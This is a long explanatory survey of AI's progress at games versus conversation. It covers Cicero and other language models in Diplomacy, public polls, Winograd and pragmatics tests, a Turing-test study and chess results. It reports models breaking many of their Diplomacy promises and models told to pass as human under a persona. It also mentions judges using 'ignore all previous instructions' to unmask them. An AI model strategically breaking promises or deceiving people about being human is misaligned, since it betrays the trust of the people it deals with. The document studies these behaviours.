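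People also distrusted Cicero, marking 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken promises to people less often than they broke promises to each other, in 0.8 per cent of messages compared with 1.5 per cent. This comparison is rough, because about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were false alarms. People admitted lying in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2 per cent of those to one another.

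Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know it might be playing. By the end of a game, players identified it with an F-score of 0.81, a measure that combines the share of Cicero opponents they caught with the share of their accusations that were correct. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so someone who accused every opponent would also have scored about 0.8 on the usual definition of the F-score. The difference in perceived lies is better evidence that people noticed something unusual about Cicero's messages.

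The researchers also ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In each game, the messages were either normal English, bare descriptions of moves, or random messages from old games. Copies that sent bare descriptions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 supply centres.

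Cicero evidently did not need to talk to itself to win, but copies of Cicero can predict each other's moves without talking. A human ally who receives a random reply, however, may well become an enemy. The researchers proposed games in which Cicero would send people only descriptions of moves, which would better test how much its English contributed.

### General language models play without special training

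In a forum discussion of Meta's announcement, *Meta AI announces Cicero*, one commenter predicted that someone would do the same with a more general model "in the next year or two". It took almost three years before *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed ordinary language models playing full-press Diplomacy without any training for it. The paper did not show that the models played as well as Cicero.

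Their software describes the board in words, lists the legal orders and passes on the messages. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score is the number of years France survives, counted from 1900 up to 1925, plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. France would score 28 if it survived to 1925 with only its original three centres. OpenAI's o3 did best with 41.2, and the small model Gemma 3 12B did worst with 29.4.

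Many of the models' difficulties were with orders rather than messages. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of their orders as invalid, even though the software had listed the legal ones. Small models were also too passive. Mistral-Small left its units in place in 59 per cent of its orders, which fell to 24 per cent after the researchers rewrote its instructions to encourage attacks. With the new instructions, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. Some of the weakness therefore came from how the researchers had explained the game.

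Four of the models broke an average of 35 to 51 per cent of their promises, according to another language model that compared their messages with their orders. Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit them most. But some of the broken promises could be mistakes, since the models often broke promises of support for another unit and also frequently got support orders wrong.

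Conversation did not necessarily help the better strategist. In full-press games, o3 outscored Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by only 0.65 points, a gap that could easily be chance. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take their territory.

These tests had no human players, and Duffy and colleagues tested the models only as France, mostly against weak opponents, so the results cannot show how the models would have done in Cicero's league. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *DipLLM* that they surpassed Cicero's performance by fine-tuning a language model with 1.5 per cent of the data Cicero needed. They trained the model to choose orders, not to negotiate.

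By June 2026, researchers were using Diplomacy to study other questions. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests translation in a variant where language models exchange messages and earn points for holding more supply centres than they have units.

### Which part was harder

Brown had expected conversation to be the main difficulty, and he was partly right, since programs reached human level in the silent game before the full one. But Cicero reached human level in the full game less than two and a half years later, even though its messages persuaded people about half as often as human ones did. Its planning was good enough to make up for its weaker negotiation. A program could therefore win without mastering negotiation, at least in fast online games, though some players had thought nobody could.

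The general models of 2025 could write fluent messages from the start, but they lacked strategy and had trouble producing legal orders and using their units actively. Researchers who started with a planning program had the opposite problem, because the program could not converse.

Cicero's success is weak evidence about open conversation. It could play only Diplomacy, and each message served an intent, meaning a set of moves on the board. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that relying on these intents limited Cicero's ability to ask questions or explain its actions, and that it did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Such an intent could not represent what a friend means when he says he liked the first half of a novel.

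OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after Meta announced Cicero. Unlike Cicero, ChatGPT had no separate planning program to choose an intent for each reply. A forecaster who expected machines to learn conversation by adding language to a game-playing program would have anticipated Cicero, but not the way fluent conversation reached the public.

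## What the public expected

Researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey tended to expect machines to master games before language. Most other people had little reason to expect that order, because the computers they knew from fiction could often do both. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 beats an astronaut at chess and thanks him for an enjoyable game. But screenwriters have a practical reason to let machines talk, since an audience can easily follow a character that speaks. Such films are therefore weak evidence of what people expected from real computers, although they made the idea of a talking machine familiar.

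### The ELIZA effect

Some people believed that a machine already understood them. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some users of his conversation program, ELIZA, were very hard to convince that it was not human. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Researchers use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words make sense to the reader.

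Technical knowledge does not always prevent people from believing that a language model is sentient. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had tested Google's LaMDA, said publicly that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him.

These are individual cases, however, and the story about the secretary has a simpler explanation. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, even though they don't think it understands them.

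### Polls about conversation, art and Go

Pew Research Center's *Life in 2050* (2010) reports a telephone survey of 1,546 American adults, conducted in April 2010. Interviewers read 779 of them a list of things that might happen in the next 40 years, including "computers that can carry on a conversation just like a human being". Among this group, 28 per cent said this would definitely happen and 53 per cent said it probably would. The total of 81 per cent was higher than for a cure for cancer (71 per cent) or astronauts on Mars (63 per cent). Respondents did not simply agree with everything, since only 42 per cent expected scientists to read thoughts from brain scans.

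Most Americans seem to have been more confident than Hofstadter, who thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. But the survey question covered 40 years, so someone who expected fluent machines in 2015 would have given the same answer as someone who expected them in 2049. The survey therefore cannot show whether people thought ChatGPT would come as soon as it did.

People were less confident about art. Pew Research Center reported in April 2014 that 51 per cent of Americans expected computers to create music, novels, paintings or other important works as good as those by humans within 50 years, while 45 per cent did not. Among college graduates, 59 per cent thought it would not happen. The two surveys used different wording and were four years apart, but they suggest that many people thought writing a good novel would be much harder for a computer than holding a conversation.

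The polls about Go were mostly about what people thought would happen next. On 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, YouGov (2016) asked 4,389 British adults whether computers would become as intelligent as humans in the next 100 years. No answer got more than 28 per cent. On 18 March, three days after the match with Lee Sedol ended, YouGov asked 5,018 British adults whether the future of AI made them more excited or afraid. The three answers got 31, 32 and 37 per cent, so neither excitement nor fear had a majority. YouGov introduced both questions with the news of AlphaGo's victory and described Go as the world's most complex board game, which may have influenced the answers. Neither question was about whether people had expected the victory.

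Many British people were already worried about AI when AlphaGo played Lee. In *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, Conn (2016) cites a British Science Association survey, published the week the match ended, in which 60 per cent of respondents feared that AI would take over jobs and 36 per cent feared that it would destroy humanity. The association had probably collected most of the answers before Lee lost, so they are poor evidence of AlphaGo's effect on public opinion.

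In South Korea, where Go is far more popular, the reaction was much stronger. People spoke of an "AlphaGo shock", and *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) describes Go as an area that people had long thought machines could not conquer. South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* quotes a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and a Korean Go correspondent who said that many people drank alcohol on the night of a defeat. Soo-Sang Lee's *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, a study of 525 articles about AI in two Korean newspapers between January 2016 and June 2017, gave the AlphaGo match its own category, alongside broad ones such as research and business. The match got a great deal of attention, and the shock suggests that many Koreans had expected Lee Sedol to win, although this evidence does not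 show how many.

There is even less evidence of what the public expected of Deep Blue. Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression* reports that about half of the people in an American poll recognised the machine's name three years after the match, but name recognition is not evidence of what people expected beforehand.

Pew asked about conversation but not games, and YouGov asked about Go but not conversation, so these polls cannot show whether the public expected AI to master games or conversation first. In June 2024 the polling company Hankook Research asked 1,000 South Koreans about AI's progress field by field (*주요 영역별 인공지능 발전 평가 및 직업 수행 전망*, 2024), but by then machines had already mastered Go and learned to converse.

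### When the public expected machines to match people

Polls about machine intelligence as a whole allow a better comparison with experts. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked 2,000 people how likely it was that machines would soon be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The one example they gave of such a task was asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent would. Anyone who expected this by 2028 presumably also expected a competent conversational machine by then.

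The table gives the median answers from *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report. The last row comes from a July 2017 pilot survey, which asked about computers as intelligent as the average human.

| Respondents | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 people in the main survey | 54% | 70% | 88% |
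| The 195 with a degree in computer science or engineering | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Pilot survey | 44% | 62% | 83% |

Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers the way Grace and colleagues had combined AI researchers' answers in 2016. The combined forecast reached an even chance in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers.

Part of this 35-year gap is due to the definitions, since the researchers had to imagine machines better than humans at every task, which is a much harder standard. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains the whole difference and point to their pilot survey, but the pilot's "average human" was also an easier standard than the researchers'. A stronger argument is that asking for probabilities by fixed dates made the researchers' forecasts later, yet the public's date was still much earlier even though the public was asked only in this format.

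The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a similar gap in a 2018 study that the chapter cites. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance by 2061, and the median non-expert by 2039. The non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

By 2026 the public was no longer always more optimistic than the experts. The public sample in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI models to complete eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts did. Software tasks are only a small part of what Zhang and Dafoe asked about, so this doesn't prove that the public lowered its expectations. Researchers certainly raised theirs after ChatGPT, but a change in the public's view is harder to find. In two successive annual polls by Public First, 56 and then 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to reach a human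 level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s.

General attitudes also changed little. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that American adults saw both risks and benefits in AI, much as they had in the university's 2022 report. But people can completely change their minds about what AI can do and still hold the same opinion of whether it is good or bad, so asking about attitudes is a poor substitute for asking when they expect AI to be able to do particular things.

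### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Newspapers provide a longer record than these polls. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. For each paragraph, they paid three people to rate on a five-point scale how optimistic it was about the future of AI, and to mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed, such as better health care or humans losing control.

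Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear if a single rater had marked it. When they checked this rule on the fear of military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that fear. Requiring two raters to agree would have removed these errors but missed 41 per cent of the paragraphs that did express it. The counts are therefore somewhat too high, which affects the level in any one year more than changes over time.

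Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fear of losing control was more than three times as common in recent articles about AI as in those from the 1980s. Complaints about slow progress were most common in 1988, during a slump in the field. Hopes for AI in health care and fears about its effect on jobs both increased.

The subjects most closely associated with AI included speech in the late 1980s, translation in the early 1990s, and chess between 1995 and 1999, when Deep Blue played Kasparov. Readers of the paper had therefore read about machines that worked with language years before the chess match.

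Deep Blue's victory does not seem to have started a lasting boom in coverage. The share of articles that mentioned AI was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply only from late 2009, twelve years after the match. AlphaGo cannot have caused the growing fear of losing control of AI, which was already common before it played Lee. Fast and Horvitz did not test whether either victory affected hopes or fears. Their data end less than three months after AlphaGo's match, too early to show a lasting change.

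Journalists may also see AI differently from their readers. To check this, the researchers trained a program to recognise comments on the discussion site Reddit that expressed the fear of losing control. This fear became more common there too between 2010 and 2015, but Reddit's users are not typical of the public either.

### Trust in machines for objective and subjective tasks

Psychological experiments suggest why people might have expected machines to be better at games than at conversation, though no poll asked them to compare the two. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments on when people rely on algorithms. People trusted algorithms more with tasks that seemed objective, such as analysing data or giving directions, than with ones that seemed to depend on opinion or intuition, such as recommending a romantic partner.

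In one experiment, researchers placed advertisements for financial and dating advice, some offering a human adviser and some an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8 per cent of people clicked on the human version and 1.6 per cent on the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. For dating advice, 2.1 per cent clicked on the human version and only 0.5 per cent on the algorithm.

Another experiment asked people to use an algorithm's forecast of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. On the researchers' measure of reliance, people who read about indicators scored 0.41, and those who read about feelings scored 0.22. When participants first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36. Much of the distrust therefore came from beliefs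 about what machines could not do.

The researchers could also change how objective a task seemed. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, from Boston University, describes two Facebook advertisements they ran for dating advice from an algorithm. More people clicked on the one that said objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose a partner. Facebook's software helps decide who sees an advertisement, so the two groups may have differed, and a click doesn't show that someone would follow the advice. However, Castelo and colleagues report that four laboratory studies with more than 1,400 people supported the same conclusions as the two large advertising studies.

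Chess seems objective in this sense because the moves and the result are definite, while comforting a friend seems subjective. People who thought this way would have trusted a machine with chess first, but trusting a machine with a task is different from predicting that it will be able to do it. A person could agree with Pew that computers would soon converse like humans and still not want one to choose a spouse for her.

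This distrust may not apply to every subjective question now that people use language models. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. An opinion on economics is much less personal than a choice of partner, so the two results do not contradict each other.

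### Experiments on the AI effect

When a machine succeeds at something people considered distinctively human, they can conclude that the machine is more like them than they thought, or that the ability matters less than they thought. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a version of the second response in *The AI Effect* (2023), which reports five studies with 5,111 participants.

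The researchers first asked people to rate how much humans and AI have each of 20 traits. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for "shared" traits, such as using logic or language, and large for "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality or beliefs. In the main experiment, as described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive traits such as personality, morality and relationships.

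This could plausibly explain the AI effect in the history of chess. If a machine can calculate, people may put more weight on what it still lacks. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game, a critic quoted in The Spokesman-Review asked whether the computer worried about its next move, or about whether its wife was bored by the length of the games, although no one had previously proposed the second concern as a requirement for playing chess well.

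Santoro and Monin, however, asked what makes someone human, whereas the AI effect in this history concerns what counts as intelligence. A person can think that morality has become more important to being human and still regard chess as a sign of intelligence. The participants also answered right after reading an article, so the result doesn't show a lasting change in their views.

Participants in these studies already saw language as a trait that humans shared with machines, which fits the confidence Americans had shown in Pew's 2010 survey. If a fluent machine made them uncomfortable, they could emphasise its lack of beliefs or personality.

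### Did it follow ChatGPT?

The day after the 1997 rematch began, The New York Times reported that pundits had been calling it another milestone for artificial intelligence even before the first game. After Deep Blue won, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were "rushing to assure us" that it was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. McDermott agreed that it was not intelligent but thought their usual argument was wrong. A year earlier, he had wrongly told his students that computers would not challenge the best players for many years.

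Some people dismissed Deep Blue, but a commentator in the Washington Examiner found the second game terrifying because the machine had "played like a human". He reported that grandmasters would have taken it for one of the great human players if they had not known who was playing.

The closest test of the AI effect after ChatGPT concerns art. *Moving the Goal Posts* compares how people judged human-made art before and after ChatGPT's release, using discussions on Reddit and reviews on the art site Artnet. After the release, people gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had reached the public a few months earlier, so the change could be a reaction to them. But in an experiment by the same researchers, people who evaluated an AI-made sculpture before a human-made one also gave more weight to such criteria than people who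 had seen only human work.

*Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. They may have held that belief for years before seeing any AI art, so a preference for human art is not enough to show that people have changed their standards.

Other studies found almost the opposite of the AI effect. According to a newsletter post by pilyoung, one study in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind* found that participants who had encountered ChatGPT questioned whether the human mind was unique in both what it could do and what it could feel. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people credit them with a more humanlike mind and then see people, particularly employees, as less human. This happened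 less when the machines also had abilities that humans lack.

Deep Blue only calculated chess moves, so it was easy to see it as unlike a person. ChatGPT answers in ordinary language and can sound sympathetic, which encourages the ELIZA effect. This difference may help explain why the reaction to ChatGPT has been more mixed. Some users may attribute feelings to it, while others insist more strongly that only humans have them. Familiarity could weaken both reactions. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, has asked whether people who routinely use AI tools still feel threatened by new advances.

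To tell whether people who say that ChatGPT does not understand language have changed their standards, we have to check what they said before it succeeded. Bender and Koller published their argument about meaning in 2020, so they did not invent it after ChatGPT's success. Hofstadter, by contrast, stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence when Deep Blue began to win.

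## Tests of nuance, tone and context, and of language models at games

Critics who doubted that machines would understand ordinary language often pointed to abilities such as knowing what a pronoun refers to or noticing that a polite answer means no. Researchers have since built tests of many of these abilities that both people and language models can take. They have also tested the same models at games, which were supposed to be easier for computers. By early 2025 a language model could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation, but leading models that year still made illegal moves in chess.

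### Pronouns that depend on the facts

In 1972, Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, gave an example that later became the pattern for a test. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit, just as Bar-Hillel's reader has to know the size of a playpen. Researchers call such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema.

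The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on these pairs in 2011. He wanted something easier to mark than the Turing test and harder to pass by trickery. The program gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to identify which of two nouns the pronoun refers to. Guessing gets half the answers right, and so does any rule that ignores the word that changes, such as always picking the nearer noun. People score about 95 per cent.

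Levesque also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" does not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. This made good schemas hard to write, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis wrote most of the original collection, at about three an hour.

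In a 2016 competition, the best of six programs solved 58 per cent of 60 similar pronoun problems. Someone tossing a coin would do as well about one time in eight. On the standard set of 273 sentences, the record rose to 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November. The successful programs were language models that developers had trained first on large amounts of text and then on sentences like those in the test.

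Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped build the test, do not think it ended up measuring common sense. Word association turned out to be enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A model can choose the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. When other researchers changed the format and the scoring to remove such clues, the specially trained models did much worse. A model might also use the fact that a large object doesn't fit into a small container to interpret a pronoun, but fail to use it when planning how to pack a suitcase.

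Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011, predicting that the challenge would attract engineers who would use "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" on this one kind of sentence and ignore the deeper problem. He was right about the test but only partly right about the method, because language models are not designed just to resolve pronouns, and GPT-3 did well without special training for the task.

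The test is also hard to translate. In French, "trophy" is masculine and "suitcase" is feminine, so the French pronoun for "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" reveals which object is too large. Translators into French and Portuguese had to change some sentences for this reason, and the Portuguese team dropped eight that it could not translate well.

### Hints, irony and tactless remarks

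Implicature is what a speaker conveys without saying it, as when the novelist's friend said he liked the first half of her book. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on 600 short exchanges in which one person answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. For example, one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves." The model had to decide whether the reply meant yes or no.

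Three of the four kinds of model they compared did little better than guessing. The fourth kind did better, and its developers had trained it on instructions written individually by people, as OpenAI did before releasing ChatGPT. People averaged about 86 per cent. GPT-4, which the team added in a later version of the study, did about as well when it reasoned step by step before answering. Training on human instructions seems to have improved this ability much more than predicting text did.

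A yes-or-no question makes the task easier than in real life, because it signals that there is something to infer. The novelist's friend did not ask her to choose between two interpretations. Small changes in how researchers present a problem can also affect the results. *PUB* (2024), a collection of fourteen tasks on implicature and other uses of context, found that models' scores varied with the hints they received, while people performed more consistently. Overall, the models scored noticeably lower than people.

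Most of these tests are in English. Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested models' understanding of implied meanings in English, German, Korean and Chinese with *MultiPragEval*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did best in all four languages, which suggests that the ability is not limited to English. However, the result may not hold for languages with hardly any written text, because all four have a great deal of it.

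In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, two other models and 1,907 people a broader set of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. They wrote new versions of the published questions in case the models had seen the old ones in training. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising irony and indirect requests, but worse at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know an important fact.

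Suppose a visitor tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, when the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 could usually tell that the remark was hurtful. But when the researchers asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. The story does leave this open, although most people would assume she didn't know. When the researchers asked which was more likely, GPT-4 answered that she didn't know. Its low score therefore came more from excessive caution than from a failure to understand the situation.

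Meta's Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the faux pas questions, but it also tended to say that the speaker didn't know in stories where nothing suggested this. That answer was always correct on the original test, so a model that always gave it could score higher than a careful human reader. The tendency showed up only in a second version of the test.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game to avoid the problem of a single correct answer. One player sees a target somewhere on a scale between two opposites, such as cold and hot, and gives a clue. The other guesses where the target is. "Bath water" should lead to a clearly colder guess than "molten lava", and a good guesser also considers why the speaker did not choose a different clue. The best language models interpreted clues about as accurately as people, while smaller models were less accurate. Giving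 good clues was harder, but models gave better ones when the researchers added an explicit calculation of how a listener would interpret each possible clue.

### Jokes

PaLM's explanation of a single joke impressed Hinton, but larger tests gave more modest results. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2023) tested models on cartoons from The New Yorker's weekly caption contest. The best model that worked from the images was about 30 percentage points less accurate than people at picking which of several captions belonged to a cartoon. GPT-4 also explained the jokes from written descriptions of the cartoons, but human judges preferred a person's explanation more than two thirds of the time.

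Two years later, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise puns or just sentences that look like them. "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" is a pun because "interest" has two meanings. Replacing "interest" with "patience" keeps the form of a joke but removes the second meaning. *Pun Unintended* found that small changes like this misled language models, which had done well on existing collections of puns. A model can evidently score well on an ordinary test by memorising famous puns or the typical form of a pun.

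All of these comparisons used models released before 2026, so the latest models may do better. There is still fairly strong evidence that models can recognise implicature and irony in short written examples, often as well as people do. The evidence on humour is weaker, and none of these studies tested whether a model would detect, over a long conversation, that someone had stopped joking.

### Five minutes with a stranger

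The Turing test does not specify which ability the machine should use. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) followed Turing's original arrangement, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person. This is harder for the machine than a one-on-one conversation because the judge can compare its answers with the person's.

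The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from a website for paid research participants. Each participant took part in eight rounds, as the judge in some and the human witness in others. The judge typed messages to the human witness and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers delayed the machine's replies to make their timing look natural. After they removed unsuitable games, 1,023 remained.

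The table shows the percentage of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the person. A judge who could not tell them apart would make this mistake half the time.

| Machine | Paid participants | Students | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
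| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

All the language models were told to convince the judge that they were human, and were given some recent news. With the persona instruction, they were also told to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Judges then chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person in almost three games out of four, twice as often as without the persona.

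The persona makes the result hard to interpret. GPT-4.5 could converse well enough to fool most judges, but only after a person told it what kind of character would be convincing. Jones and Bergen had also tried five instructions and seven models beforehand and selected the best. This is a reasonable way to find out whether any system can pass, but an ordinary chatbot without those instructions would do much worse.

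ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were paying attention. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would have fooled them 50 per cent of the time instead of 23 per cent. Still, it did slightly better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 without a persona was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found that ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5, scoring 22 per cent against 20 per cent for GPT-3.5 with its best instructions. ELIZA is neither helpful nor well informed, and those traits can easily give a chatbot away.

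Among the paid participants, ELIZA came within three points of Turing's own standard of 30 per cent, which also shows how low that standard was.

The judges mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most successful judges said something strange, or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. An experienced judge would probably use these tactics more often, so the models' high success rates apply only to ordinary people who don't know what to try.

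The median conversation contained eight messages. A machine that can keep up an invented personality for that long may contradict itself after two hours, the length of each interview in the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil. But the test does show that by 2025 a machine could hold a fluent, socially convincing conversation with a stranger, at least in English and for a few minutes.

### Language models at chess

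A person who can talk intelligently about chess can usually play it legally. Language models learned to talk about chess first. They can explain an opening or write an essay about Kasparov, but many cannot finish a game without making an illegal move.

One early model played chess surprisingly well. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) had several OpenAI models play hundreds of games against chess engines, programs built only for chess. He estimated that a version of GPT-3.5 designed to continue text played at a rating of about 1,750, the level of a decent club player, although it made an illegal move in 16 per cent of its games. The versions OpenAI had trained to chat, including GPT-4, were much less reliable. Acher concluded that this training had made the models worse at chess.

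*ChessArena* (2025) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games and ranked all of them below Maia-1100, a small neural network trained to imitate human players rated about 1,100. Some models received a list of the legal moves, and others had to work them out. The table shows how often their answers were usable.

| Model and type of game | List of legal moves | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Legal moves |
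|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |

The list helped a great deal, even for Qwen3-8B-Chess, which the researchers had trained for chess. But o3's main problem in the standard game was the format of its answers. The software could not read half of them, and very few were readable but illegal. o3 did much better in the blindfold game, where it had to keep track of the position itself, so most of its failures in the standard game cannot be explained by an inability to follow the board.

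Counting unreadable answers as illegal moves can make a model look worse at chess than it is. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts them this way but also reports them separately. Claude Opus failed to write its move in valid notation in 14.4 per cent of answers, compared with less than 1 per cent for each of the other models, including GPT-5. The difference between Claude's and GPT-5's illegal move rates in that study therefore partly reflects how well they follow instructions about notation.

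In August 2025, Google's data science platform Kaggle opened its Game Arena with a knockout chess tournament for eight general language models. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025) reports that all four quarter-finals ended 4–0. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost to OpenAI's o3 because it repeatedly failed to find a legal move within the four attempts allowed. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 also won its semi-final 4–0 and beat xAI's Grok 4 by the same score in the final. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place.

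The best language models were still weak players. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final and put Grok at a rating of about 800 and o3 at about 1,200, according to *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*. The engine Stockfish passed 3,700 on a computer rating list at about that time. In the Elo system that chess uses, a player rated R₁ should score this fraction of the points against a player rated R₂:

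1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

A player rated 1,200 would be expected to score about one point in 1.8 million games against an opponent rated 3,700. People and engines are rated against different groups of opponents, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the gap is enormous.

A knockout with four games per match is also a poor way to rank players of similar strength. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised a separate ranking based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. The first published list used more than 40 per pair, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. The models in those games worked only with text and could not use tools such as a chess engine.

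In early 2026 the Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a conversation game in which most players try to find out who is secretly a werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that poker players must deal with luck and hidden cards, while Werewolf players must judge what others say. The Game Arena now tests conversation and games together, as Diplomacy does.

### Why fluency doesn't prevent illegal moves

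A chess engine cannot make an illegal move, because programmers have built the rules into it. A language model has to infer the rules from text. Written records of chess games list the moves and rarely show the board, so the model must also work out where every piece stands. *ChessQA* (2025) cites tests in which models often fail to turn a long list of moves into an exact position.

Popular openings are an exception, since the same moves appear in many books and records. The Spectator noted that language models often begin sensibly and make serious mistakes later, and printed a game from the Kaggle final as an example. For ten moves, o3 and Grok followed a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence. On the eleventh, o3 pushed a pawn that had been blocking a diagonal, which let Grok's bishop attack o3's queen, with a rook behind it.

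Small error rates also add up in a game. If a model has a 90.6 per cent chance of giving a legal answer on each turn, as o3 did in the blindfold games, its chance of giving ten in a row is 0.906¹⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of giving forty in a row is about 2 per cent. A tournament can allow several attempts at each move, but chess players can't overlook an illegal move and carry on, as a listener can with a slightly odd sentence.

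*SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared the same models at noughts and crosses, Connect Four and chess, and found that illegal moves became more common as the rules became more complex and the number of possible moves grew. In noughts and crosses, the models almost never lost by repeatedly breaking the rules.

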